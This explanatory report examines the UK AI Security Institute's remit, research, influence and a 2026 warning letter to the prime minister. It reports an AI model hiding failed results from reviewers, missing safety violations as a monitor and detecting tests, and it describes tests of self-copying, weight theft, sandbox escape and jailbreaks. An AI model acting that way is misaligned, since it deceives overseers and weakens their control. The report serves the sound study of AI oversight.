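Critics in Britain worried mostly about the work the Institute would stop doing. When Sunak founded it, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of its scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more of them could turn the public against AI.

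Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the government would let the largest internet companies make the decisions about AI training data.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the armed forces. Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that these models were vulnerable to cyberattack and that an enemy might extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of the Institute investigating such weaknesses, but warned that superficial tests could give models a "clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted the testers kept separate from industry partnerships.

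### The Institute before and after

All of the Institute's work in 2024 came before the change of name and nearly all of its work in 2025 came after it, so the two years make a reasonable comparison. The list of posts that AISI keeps on its website is the fullest public record of its work:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on its website | 23 | 33 | 41 by 26 October |
| Crime | No separate team | New team with the Home Office | Method for testing help with fraud and cybercrime |
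| Loss of control | Work on how to argue that advanced models are safe | Tests of self-replication and of hiding abilities | Tests of escape from sealed-off environments and sabotage of safety research |
| Effects on society | Survey on whether AI should seem human | Studies of persuasion and voters; new research on resilience | Studies of productivity, flattery and whether AI admits to being AI |
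| Research grants | Call for proposals on AI's wider risks to society, up to £200,000 each | 20 grants from that call; new £5 million Challenge Fund | 60 alignment projects, in a programme worth £27 million |
| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers in May | No comparable figure | More than 100 |
| Annual budget | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | £66 million |

### Bias and other effects on society

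Bias is the clearest case of something the Institute dropped. In May 2025, less than three months after the name change, it published *Our Research Agenda*, which listed six areas of risk but did not include discrimination among them.

It is harder to say how much work stopped. The Institute had put 25 posts on its website before Kyle's speech, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias, though some of the posts may have discussed it. The clearest sign of practical interest in bias was the October 2024 call for grant proposals, which, according to Meyer, covered the danger that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce social biases. The Institute awarded 20 grants from that call in April 2025, after the change of name.

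Kyle's assurance that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias only partly answered Birtwistle. The Fairness Innovation Challenge helped people design remedies. As Kyle described it, the challenge did not test frontier models for discrimination before their release, and the Institute was much better placed to do that.

Other research on society continued, and some of it was new. Two of the six areas in the Institute's May agenda concerned society, contrary to Meyer's claim on the day of the announcement that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". Under "human influence", researchers would study how AI could persuade or deceive people, and how users might become emotionally attached to a chatbot in ways that left them open to manipulation. They had already surveyed more than a thousand people, most of whom thought that AI should say it is not human and should not express emotions.

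The other area, "societal resilience", was new in 2025. Staff planned to track how businesses and the public were using AI and to look for signs of large-scale trouble, such as people relying too heavily on AI, job losses that could threaten the economy, and markets that might become unstable when many AI agents dealt with one another. In February 2026 the Institute published a pilot study, carried out with the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models increased workers' productivity on common tasks.

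The Institute therefore still studied harm to society as a whole, but unfair treatment of particular groups was no longer one of its subjects. For example, its research on resilience would cover thousands of accountants losing their jobs to AI, but it would leave to other bodies the case of an AI system that rejected qualified accountants because of their race.

### Loss of control

Meyer also wrote that the Institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok", which was a fair inference from the press release but a mistaken one. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the Munich speech, the Institute set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

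The Institute's May agenda gave "autonomous systems" their own area. Researchers had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one task, a model had to steal another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a third model noticing. The researchers also planned to study whether models would try to preserve themselves, get around restrictions, or behave well only until they had reason to think testing was over. The Institute was also researching ways to oversee AI systems and limit the harm they could do.

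In *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, published the day after the main agenda, the AI Security Institute's alignment team said that it worked on AI systems that could cause extreme harm and "are not under human control". It knew of no technical safeguard that would remain reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. It was therefore looking for ways to make AI systems honest, even if they became more intelligent than people, because a deceptive system could hide other dangers.

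This is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Policy's view that the Institute would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", because there may be no human criminal if a model copies itself to escape control.

The Institute also put more money into alignment research. By February 2026 its alignment grant programme had chosen its first 60 projects, and new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, not all of it public money. This was more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes as a £5 million programme for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems.

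### Crime and hacking

Crime was the biggest real addition. The Institute had always worked on cyberattacks, but now it also studied fraud, embezzlement and child sexual abuse. These crimes can do terrible harm without being catastrophic in the sense that had worried Sunak's advisers. Although Kyle excluded bias from the Institute's work, he therefore also widened it to include more ordinary crimes.

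Staff and other government experts wrote requests for technical advice to test whether models would help criminals. Some had an obvious criminal purpose, such as a question about embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing, while others could have come from an honest person. Staff then repeated or reworded the requests many times and sent them to a range of models. Another language model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.

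A model that often gave substantial help was too willing to assist with crime. But the test covered only written answers to single questions, while a real fraudster could keep asking or use AI to imitate someone's voice. It also measured only a model's willingness to help, and the Institute planned uplift studies to measure how much a criminal would gain. In early 2026 the Institute published a way to test how much models could help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

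The Institute did not publish much more about hacking until 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine had expected it to be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats" after the name change. Only two of its 23 posts in 2024 mention hacking in their titles or summaries, and hardly any in 2025 were mainly about models' hacking abilities. In 2026 at least ten were, most of them published after models such as Mythos Preview had begun to complete long simulated attacks. The models' rapid improvement explains this growth better than the new name, which was adopted a year before the growth began.

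### How well do the explanations fit?

Kyle's explanation fits most of the Institute's work. Under the old name, the Institute had already tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and its research on loss of control expanded under the new one. But he was wrong to say that nothing would change, because the Institute dropped bias from its agenda and added a crime team.

Kyle may also have chosen the more accurate name partly because the Americans would like it. The odd reference to freedom of speech makes this likely, but no public document shows that the US government asked for the change. He also had domestic reasons, because the government had published a plan a month earlier to speed up the use of AI, and he argued that the public would adopt the technology more readily if someone was dealing with its dangers.

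The critics were right about bias, but the Institute did not neglect society altogether, as they had expected. Khlaaf's concern about defence is harder to test. The Institute gave no details in its research agenda of its work on dual-use science, such as biology and chemistry, and said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims. Beaumont, who had come from GCHQ, wrote that the Institute had run exercises with national-security partners during 2025, but did not describe them. The public therefore cannot tell how much time the Institute spends on work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, or whether it checks models that they plan to use.

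### Money and staff

The Institute grew, but it is difficult to connect this growth with the new name. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff in the annual report for the year to March 2026. Without a figure for early 2025, outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came after Kyle's speech.

The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year. That figure may be out of date, because in November 2026 the page still described the Institute as part of DSIT, four months after ministers had announced its move to the Cabinet Office. The Star reports £360 million in government backing, which must cover several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year. Neither figure shows whether the budget rose or fell when the name changed.

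CAISI, the American centre, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used, or nearly nine times as much.

The changes in leadership aren't clear evidence of the Institute's direction either. Beaumont, who came from an intelligence agency, was still interim director in May 2026. By September the job had gone to Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser at No 10, so the two appointments don't clearly show a move towards defence. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts that month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office. Too little is publicly known about other researchers' departures to tell whether anyone left because of the new name.

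## What effect has the Institute had on companies, laws and other governments?

The Institute tests models, publishes papers and writes software, but this work has an effect only if a company, Parliament or another government does something differently as a result. Official accounts mostly record the work rather than its effects. In DSIT's annual report, published in July 2026, the department's top official listed the models the Institute had tested, its access agreements with companies and its growth in staff. DSIT placed the Institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content online, a figure that could stay the same even if the Institute closed.

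The best evidence that the Institute has had an effect concerns the safeguards of two American companies. Other governments borrowed from the British model, although some would probably have set up similar bodies anyway. Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

### What have companies fixed?

In January 2025 TIME judged that the Institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. Two people told the magazine that the test of Google's Gemini Ultra had found no significant, previously unknown risks. British and American testers could routinely get past the safeguards of a Claude model, but TIME reported no change by Anthropic in response.

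Later accounts are more specific. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with both governments' testers, and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's. The website brainai-pro summarised OpenAI's post in *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes the boldest claim.

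| Product | What the testers did | What the company did | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The British and American institutes each tested several versions of Anthropic's filter against jailbreaks before release | Strengthened its tools against misuse | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | From May 2025 the British institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, working to a weekly rhythm | Used the results to speed up improvements | OpenAI, in brainai-pro's summary |
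| GPT-5 | The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses related to biological weapons | Fixed all of them before release | CEPA |
| ChatGPT Agent | The American institute found two security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time | Fixed both within one business day | OpenAI, in brainai-pro's summary |

The last case is the most precise, and the Americans deserve the credit for it. The second and third probably describe the same work. CEPA's version is secondhand, and its writer held a fellowship in Google's public policy programme. She also wrote that the Institute had warned that Anthropic's Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The Institute's tests on undefended practice networks could not show that. Her claim that OpenAI fixed every weakness therefore needs confirmation from someone who saw the repairs.

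The Institute's own figures show how many vulnerabilities testers found, but not how many of them the developers fixed. Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that an exercise with the company Grey Swan had identified 62,000 in AI agents. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described working with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used", but he named no example.

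Evidence of the repairs therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which choose what to publish and benefit from looking responsible. But the companies also had to admit that outsiders had found weaknesses in their safeguards, and the Institute independently reported finding weaknesses at both. British testers probably helped to strengthen the two companies' safeguards in 2025, especially against biological misuse.

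The size of the improvement is much harder to judge. The Institute compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems, and its experts took far longer to get past those of the later one. Some of that progress may have come from the Institute's earlier attacks, and some from the companies' own testers, who might have found the same weaknesses without help.

None of these accounts mentions a company cancelling or postponing a release because of the Institute's tests. A company might have done so privately, but the public record shows only that companies fixed products they went on to sell.

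At the summit it co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, the British government also obtained a broader, voluntary promise from 16 AI companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. According to Ilott and Leung, the Institute then planned a conference at which developers could compare their safety policies. Ministers and diplomats deserve at least as much credit for the promise as the Institute's testers do. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants binding rules, noted that Peter Kyle had said Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory.

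### Why is there still no AI bill?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government also planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament would define its role. They called this a critical step towards giving it the power and independence it needed. According to ControlAI's briefing, ministers repeated the promise in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to speed up the use of AI.

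By August 2025 the government had still not begun public consultation on its AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). A witness told a parliamentary committee of a rumour that the consultation would slip into the following year. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

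On 20 May 2026 an MP asked what ministers would do to move beyond voluntary commitments. In reply, a minister cited existing regulation of AI at the point of use, new powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content, and the Institute's work, but did not propose a frontier AI bill.

That September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill, having heard ten sessions of evidence and received more than 70 written submissions for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Announcing its conclusions in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor stop the release of a dangerous one. It wanted the bill to ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others that posed a high risk, and create a single regulator able to punish companies.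 Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline for a government response passed without any commitments.

The committee wanted a different law from the one Labour had promised. It was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and it wanted duties for everyone from the developer of a model to the business using it. Labour's promise covered only a few frontier AI companies, so a government could keep it without addressing most of the committee's complaints.

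Some people think the Institute has made a law seem less urgent. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, describes the argument that Britain needs no regulation of models because the Institute already protects it. He replies that the Institute can advise developers to reduce a risk but cannot force them to. Ministers have come close to the argument he criticises by citing the Institute when MPs asked for binding rules. Narayan told parliamentarians that it "complements" existing regulation with a deeper understanding of models.

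The order of events suggests that the Institute was not the main cause of the delay in passing an AI law. Seven months before it founded the Institute, Sunak's government had decided not to legislate on AI for the time being. Labour promised binding rules when the Institute had been running for more than half a year, so its existence did not make a law look unnecessary at that point. Ministers became less keen on a law during 2025, when they were seeking investment from AI companies and trying to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. Those pressures probably mattered more than the Institute did. The Institute made the delay easier to defend, because ministers without a bill could still point to it as a credible response to AI risk.

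The opposite argument is that the Institute supplies the knowledge a good law needs. If Parliament wants to impose extra duties on models that can plan a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon, someone has to measure those abilities. In early 2025 the Institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation.

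Nearly two years later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee called the Institute's work "invaluable" but saw its limits as a reason to legislate, since voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when the Institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

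The committee's reasoning is convincing, and it also shows how little of the Institute's knowledge has made it into law. Britain has no frontier AI law to which Parliament could add a threshold. For now, the Institute has contributed only evidence that a future government could use in legislation.

Supporters of a law also disagree about who should enforce it. ControlAI wants to turn the Institute into an independent regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for a narrow bill on frontier safety but against having the Institute enforce it, since companies and researchers might trust the Institute less if it could punish them. Under that plan, the Institute would become an independent technical body that improves tests and supports outside evaluators.

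Keeping the Institute separate from a regulator might protect less of companies' trust than supporters hope. A company that knew the Institute would pass its findings to a separate regulator could be just as guarded with the testers as if the Institute were the regulator itself. But the Institute's scientists could report what they found without also having to decide on a penalty, and the regulator could hire the lawyers and investigators that such decisions require.

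### Did other governments copy Britain?

By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own institutes. That November an international network brought together ten members: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since established institutes.

Totals for the institutes set up in other countries vary because sources count different things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that ten other countries had set up similar organisations, but the network's ten members included Britain and the EU, so only eight were other countries. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven later institutes, adding India and leaving out Kenya and Australia. It also called Britain's the only well-resourced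 one, so governments with new institutes could not necessarily test frontier models.

The British example mattered more in some places than in others:

- The United States set up its institute at the same time as Britain. The two governments were talking to each other, but this looks more like parallel action than imitation.
- The EU was already completing its AI Act before the Bletchley summit. Its AI Office has a legal mandate to evaluate advanced models, which the British institute lacks, so the EU would very probably have built something similar without Britain.
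- Japan and Singapore acted within about six months of Bletchley. The timing suggests British influence but doesn't prove it.
- Canada had direct British help. In May 2024 AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with the Canadian institute to share expertise and allow staff to work in each other's organisations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain often assisted the newer institutes. Several national institutes now use Inspect, the British testing software, and would otherwise have had to write their own programs before they could run a test. Their use of Inspect is a clearer effect of Britain's work than the number of institutes, since a government can name an institute after the British one and give it little to do.

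Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the Institute and the Bletchley summit with an industry of firms and think tanks that provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The Institute may have caused some of that growth, but two of their examples, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, existed before it did. The totals therefore measure the whole industry rather than the Institute's contribution to it.

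Britain's closest partnership was with the United States. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to make their testing methods compatible, and by November they had run several joint exercises. In one, they found that a Claude model was better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The British institute announced an office in San Francisco. In 2025 both institutes tried to break the same Anthropic safeguards, which gave the company two sets of expert criticism before it released its models.

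Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that the partnership was "very robust". In September 2026 the White House still asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. Cooperation between scientists had improved the tests but had not guaranteed Britain access to new models.

The wider network has become less ambitious, at least in name. In May 2024, 28 governments and other partners agreed in Seoul that, without suitable safeguards, frontier models should not have certain abilities, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight. Ilott and Leung wanted the institutes to turn this agreement into specific red lines, find ways to tell when a model was approaching one and decide in advance how governments would respond.

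By the end of 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presented the change as a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. The new name also describes a narrower purpose, since governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what to do if the result is alarming. The narrower purpose probably makes it easier to keep governments with different policies in the network, but it leaves out agreement on a response, which was the hardest part of what Ilott and Leung had hoped to build.

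The International AI Safety Report depended most on Britain, because the British government commissioned it at Bletchley and the Institute provided the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. Yoshua Bengio chaired a drafting team that drew on experts from 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU. The team published an interim version in May 2024 and planned the full report for the Paris summit the following February.

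The report gave governments a common account of the evidence, and both ministers and their critics used it. Kyle cited its warning about dangerous models when he explained the Institute's remit in 2025. The witness who complained about the delayed consultation said the government had no comprehensive plan for the risks set out in "their own" report. Laws or treaties that governments adopted because of the report are harder to find. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel, which shows that governments want such assessments but may reduce the British-backed report's role.

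### Can voluntary testing keep people safe?

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against relying on the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers spoke to dozens of people in industry, universities and campaign groups, and argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that testing models could not establish that AI was safe for the public. They gave three reasons.

Companies can make a model look better by training it on the test questions or choosing tests it will do well on. They can also change a product after testing, and even a small change may weaken its safeguards. The researchers feared a "bait-and-switch", in which the Institute tests one version and the public gets another. Their most basic objection was that safety depends on how people use a system, so a test of GPT-4 cannot show whether an app built on it will be safe for the people who rely on that app.

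The researchers contrasted this with drug regulation. A drug regulator knows which illness a drug is meant to treat, can weigh its benefits against its harms and can refuse to approve it. The Institute could do none of this. The researchers wanted it to work with regulators in particular fields, perhaps starting with AI tools the government was trying out. They also wanted Parliament to give the Institute and the regulators access to models and training data, along with the power to block unsafe releases.

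The Institute has since dealt with part of this criticism. It keeps its most sensitive questions private, which makes it harder to train models on them. In 2025 it tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and its work on ChatGPT Agent covered a product as well as its underlying model. None of this would show how well a chatbot gives advice in a busy clinic.

According to CEPA, the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the critics, later described the British testers' work as "world-leading". Its researchers later found that evaluations are useful but need to work alongside other ways of governing AI, as ITPro reported in *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

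One difficulty with their proposal is deciding who has to prove what when tests are too unreliable to show that a model is safe. Tests can still reveal a danger, so a regulator could reasonably block a model after testers had shown that it gave substantial help with a biological weapon. An approval system like the one for medicines would instead require the company to show that its model was safe enough before selling it, and nobody yet knows how to do that for the most capable models. A strict version of the rule could therefore keep all of them off the market, which would please some campaigners but not a government seeking AI investment.

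A separate complaint, noted by TIME, is that the Institute could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions, which get expert testing and can still release whatever they like. DSIT's budget for the four years to 2030 includes £240 million for the Institute, or about £60 million a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that AI companies might have to pay fees towards their own regulation, as drug companies and banks do.

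People inside the Institute reply that a state without its own experts would have no say in how companies develop AI. Ian Hogarth called work on AI safety "a global public good", meaning that people everywhere benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. That argument is good when testing leads to a fix, because a safeguard that British testers helped strengthen protects every user of the model and anyone its misuse might have harmed.

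Companies seem happy with the arrangement. In Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Sherman, a witness from a technology company, praised the Institute as "a global thought leader". The praise may reflect excellent work, light demands on the industry, or both. Fees would settle who pays for the tests but leave open who acts on the results.

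## What happened when the Institute itself warned a prime minister in 2026?

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee the following afternoon, and No 10 published the letter the same day. The warnings in 2023 had come from company executives, investors and outside scientists, while this one came from the government body that Sunak had founded to look for such dangers.

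### What the directors told Burnham

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They cited figures from two companies, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

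Nobody outside the companies has audited either figure. OpenAI's figure measures what the agents' work was worth at some price, which is a poor guide to what the agents discovered. Anthropic's is more informative, mainly because it rose so much in six months.

The directors also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. As evidence they cited the Institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra checked records of AI behaviour, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the written reasoning behind the behaviour, perhaps because it made the violations sound justified. This matters because people may need AI to do these checks if they can't keep up themselves. Astra also suspected it was being tested in 85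 per cent of runs, so it might behave differently outside tests.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. They were more confident that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and said there was no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

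Burnham went a little further than they did, telling MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment on a passage he had just read out.

### How AI could come to build AI

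Recursive self-improvement means AI developing more capable AI, which then develops still more capable AI, without needing people at any stage. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, distinguishes this from current practice. Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. But people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

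Research speeds up most when AI takes over the last human tasks. Suppose AI instantly did 26 per cent of a project that used to take 100 days, while people did the rest at their old pace. The project would take 74 days, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI took over 90 per cent, research could go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Real research would speed up less if experiments had to wait for computer chips, and the Institute's staff say that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't show that a runaway process has begun.

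Faster research would bring dangerous abilities sooner, such as skill in hacking or biology, and leave less time to measure them and build safeguards. Less obviously, each generation of AI would have more influence over the next. If a model that hides failed results helped train and test its successor, people might not learn that the successor had the same fault.

Much of this would happen inside a company before it had a finished model to release, so the Institute's access to unreleased models would come late in the process. The Institute had already acknowledged in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

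### How strong is the warning?

Journalists who doubted Burnham in the first week mostly questioned whether he could carry out his plan. One objection to the letter itself is that it relies on company figures, and to impress investors, a company might exaggerate how much of its research is done by AI. The Institute's own test of Astra doesn't depend on such claims, but it concerns how the model behaves, so it cannot confirm that research is accelerating.

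The directors' last point is harder to test. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*). If a lack of evidence is no reassurance, a sceptic may ask what would count against the warning. The reasonable answer is to collect better evidence, for instance by having companies report regularly how much research AI does and how much faster new models arrive as a result. If AI led most of the work for a year and progress did not speed up, the directors' fear would look much less justified.

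The Institute also has an interest in being taken seriously, since alarm can bring it money. The letter could help its directors win funding in later years, but the Budget's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence and the £200 million from the last spending review both came before it.

Both sides can cite the companies' behaviour. According to Stuff, Anthropic's leaders have called for a globally coordinated way to pause over recursive self-improvement. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign group's statement published eleven days before the letter, accused the company of rushing towards it. A company can sincerely fear a race and still join it if it expects its rivals to carry on, which is a reason to want rules that bind them all rather than rely on any one company's restraint.

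### What was already under way

Burnham had chosen his main policy before the letter arrived. On 22 September he told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to secure an agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. He also argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

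On the day of Burnham's speech, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The next day the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. She was giving up her full-time posts, so the appointments kept her advice available but did not add to the expertise around Burnham. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course".

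On 12 October ministers announced security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Two pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and the government would extend the programme. Officials would also prepare for serious AI agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

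These preparations followed several cases in which models hacked organisations during testing. An OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and this took months to detect and disclose, according to a security executive quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

Some of the October measures were only proposals. The government said it would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider rules to deal with loss of control, and would look at how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. But the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that day, said the Institute wanted to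 develop good practice with developers, not mandate requirements for them. That practice might later become formal standards.

Parliament was pressing for more. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of four AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report of 18 November listed gaps including the lack of controls on how companies use AI internally and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous project.

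### Burnham's response

On Friday 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which took services offline as a precaution. According to the Liaison Committee's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He said there was no evidence so far that they had taken personal data. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the increase may be because organisations were more alert to such attacks.

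On the Saturday, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked them what their research showed, how worried they were and what governments should do. Those calls were the day before the date on the letter, so they were not a response to it. A call to Sam Altman of OpenAI was still to come.

Burnham said his statement on Monday came partly from the letter and partly from conversations with company leaders and other governments, and that he had taken "considerable advice" first. No 10 had probably prepared much of the statement before Sunday, but the letter gave Burnham an authoritative reason for it that he could read aloud.

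His announcements differed in how firm they were:

| Announcement | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | Decided |
| Investigation of the DWP attack and review of all departments' cyber defences | Ordered because of the attack |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promised; it would commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services |
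| Details of international standards from the Institute | Promised before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI | Aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| British law on frontier AI | No bill; Burnham wants international principles first |

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested some of them might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should be used for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and kept from people who would misuse it.

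The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to meet. If nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend, no company can promise full control of its current models, let alone more capable ones. Negotiators will have to turn the principle into something a company can do, such as stopping a project when tests show that its staff can no longer oversee it. The four guardrails do not specify who could order a company to stop.

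Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked whether the companies would accept the principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the companies had told him "intervention is needed". His reply suggests they may support rules in general, but MPs can't tell from it whether Anthropic would let outsiders publish what they find.

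Other governments may be harder to persuade. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". An agreement among fewer countries would be easier to reach, but it would achieve little if it left out the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

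Timing is another difficulty, because the leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will still put international agreement before a dedicated British law. This order makes some sense, because Britain has little power over American companies and common rules would stop them from choosing the most lenient country. But waiting for agreement fits badly with the directors' warning that clear evidence may come too late. Parliament could require companies to report serious incidents in Britain while diplomats negotiate the rest, and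 that law would give Britain something concrete to propose.

### How the warning compares with those of 2023

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Scientists, investors, company leaders and advisers | Directors of the government's own Institute |
| Evidence available | Growth in computing power, early experiments and forecasts | Three years of tests, plus company figures on AI's share of research |
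| Secrecy | Public essays and statements, but private meetings that participants recall differently | Letter published within a day; some tests and company data still private |
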